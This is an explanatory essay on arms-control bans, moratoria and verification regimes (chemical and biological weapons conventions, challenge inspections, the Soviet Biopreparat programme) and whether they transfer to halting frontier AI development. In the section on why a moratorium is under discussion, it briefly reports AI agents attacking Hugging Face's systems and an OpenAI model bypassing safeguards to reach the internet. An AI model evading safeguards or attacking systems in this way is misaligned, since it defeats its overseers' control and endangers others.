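# International bans and moratoria on dangerous technologies, and whether they transfer to AI research

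## What a moratorium is, and what one on AI would have to stop

A moratorium is the suspension of an activity. In international affairs the activity is usually military, such as testing a weapon, and the suspension often begins as one government's public promise. Moratoria are one of several kinds of restraint that states have placed on technologies they judged too dangerous, along with treaties against chemical and biological weapons, ceilings on missiles and limits on nuclear tests. Scientists have also paused lines of research, though less often, while they assessed the risks. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and some legislators have proposed a similar halt to the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Opponents think a halt would be unworkable or harmful. Much of the argument is about what the older restraints achieved and whether AI resembles the technologies they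 restrained.

### Suspensions, bans and limits

Simon Cleobury, an arms control specialist, defines a moratorium in a 2024 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities. The promise binds the state politically but not legally, and the state can revoke it at any time. The United States, for example, has declared a moratorium on testing missiles that fly directly from the earth's surface to a satellite. Such promises rarely come with inspections. Other countries would notice an anti-satellite test anyway, but inspections matter more for fissile material, the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all have moratoria on producing it for weapons, and Cleobury concedes that outsiders can hardly know whether production has stopped. He still thinks moratoria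 are useful, because they can help lead to a treaty and because a promise becomes politically harder to break once a state has kept it for decades.

A moratorium can also be a suspension that several states agree to in writing, with checks on compliance and a date or condition for ending it. A worldwide halt to AI development would probably need to be this kind, because rivals would have little reason to rely on a promise without checks.

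A ban is a standing legal prohibition, usually in a treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, orders bans and related restrictions by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Non-proliferation rules apply earliest and are meant to keep the underlying technology from spreading to those who don't have it. A ban leaves the technology accessible but forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon, as the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines does. A numerical limit allows the weapon up to a ceiling. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for example, let the United States and the Soviet Union build missile defences at two sites each, and a later protocol cut this to one. A ban on use lets states keep the weapon but forbids them to use it. The standard example is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits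 the use of chemical and biological weapons.

A complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). A single forbidden missile proves that a ban has been violated, while checking a limit requires inspectors to count missiles. This was one reason the negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty chose to eliminate a whole class of missiles rather than let each side keep a few.

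### Verification in four steps

UNIDIR defines verification as gathering and analyzing information to judge whether parties are keeping an agreement. The work has four steps: a state declares what it has, others observe, someone judges the evidence, and someone responds. UNIDIR treats the response separately, as a matter of compliance and enforcement, but a government that expects no response has little reason to fear discovery.

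A declaration is a party's formal statement of the stocks, sites or activities that the treaty covers. It usually gives their locations, numbers and technical characteristics when the treaty took effect, and the party then updates it, often every year. Inspectors can compare the declaration with what they find.

Observation can be remote or on site. National technical means are a state's own satellites, aircraft, listening posts and other sensors, though in practice the term is a euphemism for all of its intelligence sources. Some treaties make remote observation easier. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I, 1991) obliged each side to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so that the other's satellites could count the missiles. On-site inspectors may come on a fixed schedule or at short notice. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one party demands at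 another's site because it suspects a breach. Some treaties let the inspection go ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it, while others require that body to vote in favour. Because hosts worry about losing military and commercial secrets, many treaties allow managed access, which lets the host cover equipment or switch off computers that have nothing to do with the agreement.

Someone must then decide what the evidence means. Large multilateral treaties often have a permanent organisation with its own technical staff. The American and Soviet governments preferred to judge for themselves. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes these assessments as almost always a matter of judgement, and sometimes of politics. The usual test is whether the system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation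 early enough for the other parties to act. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence". Imperfect checks still deter violations, because a party that cheats cannot be sure it will go unnoticed.

Responses to a violation range from asking for an explanation to withdrawing from the treaty. The United Nations Security Council can also impose sanctions or authorise force. These measures have little effect on a government that does not mind being caught.

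A dispute over a Soviet radar shows the steps at work. The ABM Treaty required each side to put its large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could track missiles overhead and guide interceptors for a nationwide defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large inland radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The United States rejected that account, raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission in 1983 and published its finding the next year. According to Podvig and Woolf, Soviet planners had chosen the site for convenience, and the radar could not have contributed meaningfully to a national defence. The United States therefore needed no military countermeasure. It pressed the case anyway, partly because the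 breach cast doubt on other Soviet promises. The accusation was also useful to an administration defending its own controversial missile defence programme. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. The episode is encouraging about detection but is weaker evidence about urgent cases, because the radar did not change the military balance and the United States could argue over it for years.

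Verification is harder when a technology is dual use, meaning that it has both permitted civilian uses and forbidden or dangerous ones. In the case of nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency devotes enormous resources to confirming that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully. Only a tiny minority of them might cheat, but every state with the equipment could misuse it. Verification is also harder when there is a risk of breakout, a secret or sudden move from compliance to a forbidden capability. Cleobury's RSIS paper doesn't use the word, but it describes the danger that a country will keep its moratorium on testing while quietly preparing to test, then revoke the moratorium once it is ready. The other parties' main concern is the response window, the time they have to respond to a violation before the violator benefits from it.

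### How frontier AI is made

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Engineers choose a design, set the weights to random values and start a training program. The program gives the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the fragment that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of fragments. Developers call this stage pretraining. In later stages, they have the model attempt tasks, such as writing software, and adjust the weights to make attempts like the good ones more likely.

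Making such a model takes ideas, data and chips. The ideas are the designs and training methods, which exist in papers, code and researchers' heads. The data are text, images, recordings and worked examples, stored in files that people can copy in moments. The chips, by contrast, are specialised processors that a few companies make with great difficulty. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres that need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at one such site, the Stargate facility in Texas.

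A training run is the use of those chips on one model, commonly for weeks or months. Its size is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The sum is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in useful work × seconds

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they do useful work 40 per cent of the time. In 100 days they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A tenth as many chips would take 1,000 days to reach the same total, so having fewer hidden chips would delay a violator but not necessarily stop it.

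Inference means running a model after it has been trained. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, though a popular service produces a vast number of answers. The trained weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model. A moratorium on training alone would therefore leave existing models in use.

The chips, data centres and power supply in this chain are physical, as is a training run while it lasts, whereas the ideas, data and weights are information. Most proposals for outside control therefore start with the hardware, but it is dual use, because the chips that train a new model can also run an old one. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher, argues in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers could separate the two uses by making chips that run existing models efficiently but restrict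 operations that training requires. He and his co-authors propose that factories make only such chips during a pause of perhaps ten years.

The division between training and inference is less clear in research. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a finished model designed quantum circuits, received scores from an automatic evaluator and improved its designs with no human input between rounds. A model that can work this way on AI itself helps to develop its successors through inference alone, so the ideas advance even when no large training run is under way.

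### Why a moratorium is under discussion in 2026

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. Calls for a halt grew stronger in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models because one had bypassed safeguards and reached the internet. Advocates of a halt fear that developers will build a system nobody can control, and that AI's use in research is shortening the time left to prevent this. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records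 one such call, which covers frontier AI. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's reason, that such systems would be "too powerful for humans to control".

Opponents of a moratorium fear what would happen if careful developers stopped. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares many of the advocates' concerns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks, and asks the industry to slow down. Yet he calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" in an essay quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He argues that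 authoritarian states might build the technology first, and that humanity would lose great benefits, including cures for major diseases. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a long pause by American companies alone would use up their lead. The underlying disagreement is about whether developers can manage the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems. Someone who thinks no available method would keep a superintelligent system under control would not consider better testing a solution, or the lead worth having.

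### Five questions for each precedent

Whether the history of arms control supports either side depends on the details of each case. Five questions bring those details out:

1. What exactly was forbidden?
2. How much did states want the forbidden thing?
3. What could outsiders see?
4. How soon would cheating pay off?
5. What happened after detection?

The wording of a prohibition matters because parties exploit its gaps or run into them by accident. Podvig and Woolf trace many of the early disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union to vague treaty language. In a passage on poison gas reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can settle on "no gas" without much discussion, whereas "some gas" leads them to argue over how much, where and against whom.

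Even a clear rule can fail if states want a weapon enough. CNAS ranks military value as the most important influence on whether governments want restraint, and weighs it against the suffering or instability that the weapon causes. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons need care here. A paper in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection points out that extra nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. AI also has large civilian value, and private companies do most of the work on it.

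How early outsiders need to detect a violation depends on how soon the violator would gain from it. Detection after a year may be tolerable if the violator needs ten years to benefit, but disastrous if it needs only six months. The Krasnoyarsk radar took years to build and would have brought little advantage when finished, which left ample time for diplomacy. A violation that quickly produced a decisive weapon would have to be detected much earlier, ideally during the preparations.

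Detecting a violation does not by itself resolve it. The Soviet Union conceded the dispute over the radar when both it and the United States still wanted arms control. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a cruise missile that the INF Treaty prohibited, and left the treaty after the two sides failed to resolve the dispute.

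## Chemical weapons: declarations, inspections and supervised destruction

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, adopted after the gas warfare of the First World War, banned only the use of chemical weapons, so states could still make and store as many as they liked. Many governments joined with reservations that kept their right to use gas against countries outside the agreement or to answer a chemical attack in kind, according to a paper from the American National Defense University. These reservations made the Protocol close to a promise not to use gas first. Italy broke it in Abyssinia in the 1930s, and Japan, which had not joined, used gas against China. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built large stocks of nerve agents without violating the Protocol.

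The Protocol failed most plainly in the 1980s. Iraq, a party since 1931, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops for much of the 1980–1988 war. The Protocol provided no inspectors and no procedure for judging a complaint, so the United Nations Secretary-General had to send specialists. They confirmed chemical attacks in 1984 and attributed them to Iraqi forces in 1986. The Security Council condemned Iraq but imposed no penalty, partly because several powerful members feared an Iranian victory more than Iraq's use of chemical weapons. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of civilians. The Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical weapons, under inspectors with wide powers, only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991.

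By then negotiators in Geneva had been working for years on a treaty that would ban possession as well as use. They finished the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1992, and it took effect in April 1997.

### What the Convention forbids and how it checks

Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *CWC Text Excerpts*). The ban includes use in retaliation. Each party must also destroy any chemical weapons it has.

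The drafters defined a chemical weapon by its purpose so that the ban would not outlaw the chemical industry. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water but has also killed people in several wars. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include farming, medicine, research, industry and protection against gas, as the summary of India's implementing law at Indian Kanoon explains. Police may use tear gas, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. The definition covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors cannot observe intent, and an agreement on AI chips would have the same difficulty.

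Inspectors use three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to concentrate. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and states may keep only small amounts for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 contains dangerous chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in large quantities. The ban is not limited to these lists, so using an unlisted poison as a weapon is still a violation.

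Verification starts with declarations. Governments must declare any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. They must also declare civilian plants that handle scheduled chemicals above certain amounts, and many plants that make no scheduled chemicals but produced more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals in the previous year.

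The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks these declarations. It has usually planned 241 inspections a year at industrial plants and other sites with permitted activities. Notice ranges from 24 hours for a Schedule 1 site to five days for an ordinary chemical plant. Inspectors tour the site, look at its records and check that its equipment and output match the declaration. They can send samples to a network of outside laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests to stay in it, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains.

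The main American and European chemical trade associations supported the treaty. They advised the negotiators and let governments rehearse inspections at their members' plants. One reason was reputation, since Western firms had sold Iraq equipment and ingredients for its gas programme. Another was that the rules were predictable and protected trade secrets. Companies also risked losing export sales if their countries stayed out, because the CWC bans trade in Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it and requires a guarantee of peaceful use before Schedule 3 chemicals are exported to them. When the United States Senate hesitated over ratification in 1997, the American industry warned that staying out could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The CWC now has 193 parties, and only Egypt,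 Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside.

### Destroying the stockpiles

Owners of chemical weapons had to open every storage and destruction site to inspectors and monitoring instruments. The inspectors checked the stock against the declaration, then watched the owner destroy it. India's NACWC reports a total of 72,304 tonnes, made up of 70,493 tonnes of the most dangerous category and 1,811 tonnes of a less lethal one. The OPCW carried out 2,053 inspections of this work. Fourteen states also declared 97 production facilities. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses.

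Destroying the stockpiles took far longer than the treaty's drafters had planned. They allowed ten years, with a possible extension to fifteen, which made 2012 the final deadline. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both more than five years late. Safe destruction proved harder and more expensive than either country had expected, and nearby communities objected to it. Neither country used the delay to rebuild its arsenal, and because inspectors were on site throughout, each could see that the other was behind schedule and not cheating.

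Some chemical munitions that Japan left in China during the Second World War remain there, and the CWC requires Japan to remove them. China complains that Japan has missed its deadline four times and may miss the next one, in 2027, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

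Routine inspectors go to declared sites, where a careful cheat would not hide anything. For undeclared sites the drafters provided challenge inspections, which can take place anywhere on a party's territory and which the accused state has no right to refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and its annex on *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lay down the procedure:

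1. The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council at the same time. It describes the suspected breach, names the airport or border post where the team will enter, and marks the boundary of the site on a diagram.
2. The Council, a body of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three-quarters of all its members, at least 31 states, must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.
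3. The Director-General tells the accused state which site the team will visit, at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The team includes no citizens of either country, but the accuser may send an observer if the host agrees.
4. The host either accepts the requested boundary or proposes another that encloses it. It must start recording the vehicles that leave within 12 hours of the team's arrival, and must bring the team to the site within 36 hours. If they still disagree about the boundary 72 hours later, the host's version stands.
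5. While they wait, the inspectors watch the exits, check departing vehicles other than private cars, and take samples of air and soil just outside the boundary.
6. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may first use managed access, which here also lets it remove papers and restrict the analysis of samples to listed chemicals and their remains. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is innocent.
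7. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to more time. The final report follows within 30 days, and the Council considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right.

A host that uses every delay can therefore keep inspectors out of its buildings for about five days after it learns where they are going. That is long enough to move munitions, but a production line is harder to move, and chemical work tends to leave traces. National law can add obstacles. The CWC lets a host take account of its constitutional rules on searches. Under regulations published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, American officials need a criminal search warrant if a site's owner refuses consent. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not allow.

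No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a report on a workshop of 28 experts, gives several reasons. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal how it got its intelligence, and the accused may retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. Inspectors are also unlikely to find anything as conclusive as a filled shell and may report only a list of anomalies. An inconclusive report would help the suspect. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty without asking for an inspection.

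The workshop also considered a hypothetical 700-acre chemical complex that would need about 30 inspectors. Commercial flights to the country had room for only ten of them at a time, and no charter aircraft was available. British trial inspections were more encouraging. Officials concluded from them that even the most sensitive building could allow some form of access if the host prepared it carefully. Tucker reports that some officials and analysts feared the procedure would lose its deterrent effect if nobody used it. More than twenty years later, governments still have not used it and have handled even the gravest accusations in other ways.

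### Syria

In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Syria averted them by joining the CWC under an agreement between the United States and Russia, which the Arms Control Association describes in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships took them out of the country in 2014, during its civil war, and all the declared stock was later destroyed under supervision.

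Syria's declaration was incomplete, and chemical attacks continued. Sarin killed as many as 100 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. A year later, a gas cylinder dropped by a Syrian helicopter killed about 43 people in Douma, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). American missiles struck a Syrian airbase after Khan Shaykhun, and American, British and French forces hit several sites after Douma.

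Formal enforcement was much slower. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW concluded in 2017 that Syria was responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack and that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas elsewhere. Russia, Syria's ally, could veto any penalty from the Security Council, as Global Issues' *Strengthening Ban on Chemical Weapons* (2018) points out. It also vetoed an extension of the investigation. The OPCW's members then gave the organisation the power to identify attackers, since no member has a veto there. Russia tried to block the budget that paid for a new team to do this and lost by 106 votes to 19, as Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje* reports. By January 2026 the team had identified those responsible in seven cases.

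In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The suspension had little effect. Syria went on withholding information and refused one inspector a visa, according to the Daily Times' *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons*.

OPCW inspectors got real access in Syria only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. His government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had reason to suspect about 100 more. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions and announced 18 arrests, according to Karabacak's *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (2026). OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights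 in July. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, but the bombs were empty. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that 19 of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about the original declaration remain open.

Syria has since given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents, and inspectors found more suspected weapons equipment in early November, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports. The inspections may now have to stop for lack of money. The OPCW is short about a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its 2026 contribution by October. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the Director-General has ordered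 a December pause in operations, including deployments to Syria.

The OPCW's staff rightly doubted Syria's declaration from the start, but for ten years their doubts did not lead them to the undeclared weapons. The 2013 agreement still removed a large stock of chemical weapons from a government willing to use them, and this required a credible threat of force.

### Novichok and the war in Ukraine

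In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after coming into contact with the poison months later. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. More than twenty Western and allied countries expelled Russian diplomats.

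Novichoks were not on the schedules, but using one as a weapon already violated the CWC, which defines chemical weapons by their purpose. The parties agreed in 2019 to add them, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to SIPRI. UNIDIR (2022) questioned whether this technical amendment had solved the underlying compliance problem or only masked it for a time. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Russia, and laboratories found a Novichok-type agent in his samples.

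In October 2021, 45 states used a CWC procedure to ask Russia to explain the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. Meier and Kelle (2021) call such requests the softest compliance instrument in the treaty. Russia replied with 235 pages that attacked the questions and some of Navalny's colleagues, according to RFE/RL. It had also invited OPCW inspectors, but set conditions that prevented the visit. A challenge inspection would probably have achieved little, because the amount needed for an assassination is so small that the work could be hidden in a few rooms. Russia has suffered diplomatically, and in November 2025 it failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

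The allegations from Ukraine mostly concern tear gas. Ukrainian and Western officials accuse Russian troops of using it to drive soldiers out of trenches and into the open, where they can be shot. In May 2024 the OPCW considered the evidence insufficient. That November it reported that two laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. The OPCW team had no mandate to assign blame, as Reuters' *Tear gas used on Ukraine battlefield, chemical weapons agency finds* explains, so Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* went too far in treating the report as a finding against Russia.

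In November 2026, a Ukrainian investigation of the same attack, assisted by the OPCW, tied the grenade to Russian forces. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, reports that investigators relied in part on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that appears to show a drone dropping the grenade. They also traced grenades of this kind to a Russian state factory, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Ukraine is a party to the war, but the OPCW has confirmed that the investigation's methods met its standards. Ukraine's larger claim of 14,000 such incidents rests mainly on its own records. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

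The response so far has been American, British and European sanctions and a joint demand from 34 countries and the European Union that the attacks stop. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that these governments also want the OPCW to identify the perpetrators.

### Inspection or lost military value

The destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons may show that inspection works, or it may show that armies gave up something they no longer much wanted. Gas works best against people without protection, such as Abyssinian troops in the 1930s or Syrian families in their basements. Soldiers with masks and suits can keep fighting, and the attackers must wear the same hot, clumsy equipment to advance through their own gas. Neither superpower is known to have used its nerve agents during the Cold War. *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an essay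 on the specialist blog The Trench, argues that assassins also rarely choose nerve agents, because simpler methods are more effective.

Lost value cannot be the whole explanation, though. The United States resumed production of chemical weapons as late as 1987, and the Soviet Union held the largest stockpile in the world. Each kept gas largely to deter the other from using it. A weapon kept for that purpose becomes unnecessary once the enemy has given it up, but someone has to confirm that the enemy has done so. Inspectors did this for the declared stockpiles, which let governments that were already willing to disarm do so together over many years, despite missed deadlines.

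The Chemical Weapons Convention achieved much less where a government still wanted the weapons. Assad kept part of his arsenal because gas was useful against towns he could not easily retake. If the charges against Russia are right, it has kept using chemicals where they still offer an advantage, against soldiers in trenches and individual enemies. Other states could respond slowly because the attacks, though terrible for the victims, did not threaten their own security. The record therefore offers little evidence about how inspectors would fare against a major power hiding something it considered decisive, and the procedure the drafters designed for such a case has been used only in exercises.

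## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), like the Chemical Weapons Convention, bans an entire class of weapons, but it has almost no means of checking that its parties comply. It has 189 member countries and no independent inspection body, according to Prior (2026) in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The chemical treaty has the OPCW, while the BWC has a support unit of four people, one of them in a temporary post, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

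### Nixon's decision and the treaty

President Richard Nixon gave up the United States' biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The country had worked on such weapons since the Second World War and held a stockpile of them. Nixon promised to destroy the stockpile and limit American work to defences such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the promise to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* quotes his warning that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction".

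Nixon's advisers also had practical reasons for giving up biological weapons. The weapons acted slowly, depended on the weather and could infect the attacker's own troops, so generals could not rely on them. Nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, and American research might show poorer countries how to make them. The United States was therefore giving up little, and Nixon asked for nothing in return.

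Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union first insisted that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, then dropped this demand in 1971 and agreed on a text with the United States. The British draft would have let the United Nations Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the two superpowers left this provision out. The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

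Each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. It also gives up equipment designed to deliver them as weapons. Whether an agent is banned depends on its purpose, as in the later chemical treaty, but the BWC has no schedules to show which organisms matter most. The ban covers development but does not mention research, and parties may study dangerous organisms to defend against them. Parties had nine months to destroy any weapons they held, but they did not have to declare the weapons or let anyone observe their destruction.

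A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. The Council may investigate, and all parties must cooperate if it does. The weakness of this route is that the treaty's sponsors, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, could each veto an inquiry into their own conduct.

No state made a formal complaint to the Council under the treaty until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The parties first held a consultation in Geneva. According to the American account in HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine*, Russian diplomats handed out a proposed joint statement with their conclusions before the Americans and Ukrainians spoke. Russia then asked the Council to investigate. Only China voted with it. The United States, Britain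 and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

A stronger treaty was probably impossible in 1972. The Soviet Union did not accept foreign inspectors on its territory until the late 1980s, and the American and British governments doubted that inspectors could verify a biological ban. Those two governments accepted a ban without inspections because they thought the weapons had little military value, but the Soviet leadership came to disagree.

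### What the Soviet Union did after signing

Soon after signing, the Soviet government began to expand its biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it created Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and did make some real medicines, but worked for the military. The defence ministry's own laboratories and others under the agriculture and health ministries were also part of the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the 1980s. They worked at dozens of sites, and some plants were ready to start mass production in a war.

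Leading Soviet scientists had persuaded the government that the new genetics would produce far better weapons than those Nixon had abandoned. Many people in the programme also assumed that the Americans were cheating. Alibek said he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. The lack of inspectors hid the Soviet violation and also allowed Soviet officials to keep believing in an American one.

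In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, and the United States raised the matter in 1980. Soviet officials gave the same explanation, and the United States could not demand a visit. Soviet doctors repeated the story to American audiences in 1988, and some respected Western scientists found it plausible.

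One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The security police had taken the hospital records, but local pathologists had hidden tissue samples, and the team got names and dates from families and gravestones. The team mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had been in a narrow strip extending from the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, just before the outbreak began. This was strong evidence of a leak, but it came more than thirteen years after the outbreak, and only once the Soviet Union had collapsed.

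Defectors revealed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described it as much larger than Western intelligence had imagined. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed the account. The American and British governments pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him while other agreements were in progress. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The Soviet hosts kept some rooms closed and denied everything, but the experts saw buildings and test chambers that vaccine work could not explain.

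President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered an end to the programme. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's facilities, beginning with civilian sites. American and British teams visited Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams went to American and British ones, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, and claimed to find them suspicious. Military laboratories were to follow, but the three governments never agreed on terms for those visits, and by the mid-1990s the process had stopped. Russia's main military laboratories have stayed closed to foreign inspectors, and the United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

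### The attempt to add inspectors

In 1991 the BWC's parties asked a group of government experts whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, including declarations, satellite images, interviews, sampling, inspections and permanent monitoring. It considered what each measure could reveal, what it would miss and how intrusive it would be. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could help to tell permitted from forbidden work. For example, an inspector who has a plant's declaration can ask why the plant has equipment that its stated product does not need.

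Negotiations on a binding protocol to the treaty began in 1995. By March 2001 their Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A small organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, though the host would have decided how much the visitors saw. The organisation could also have investigated alleged attacks and suspicious facilities, whether declared or not.

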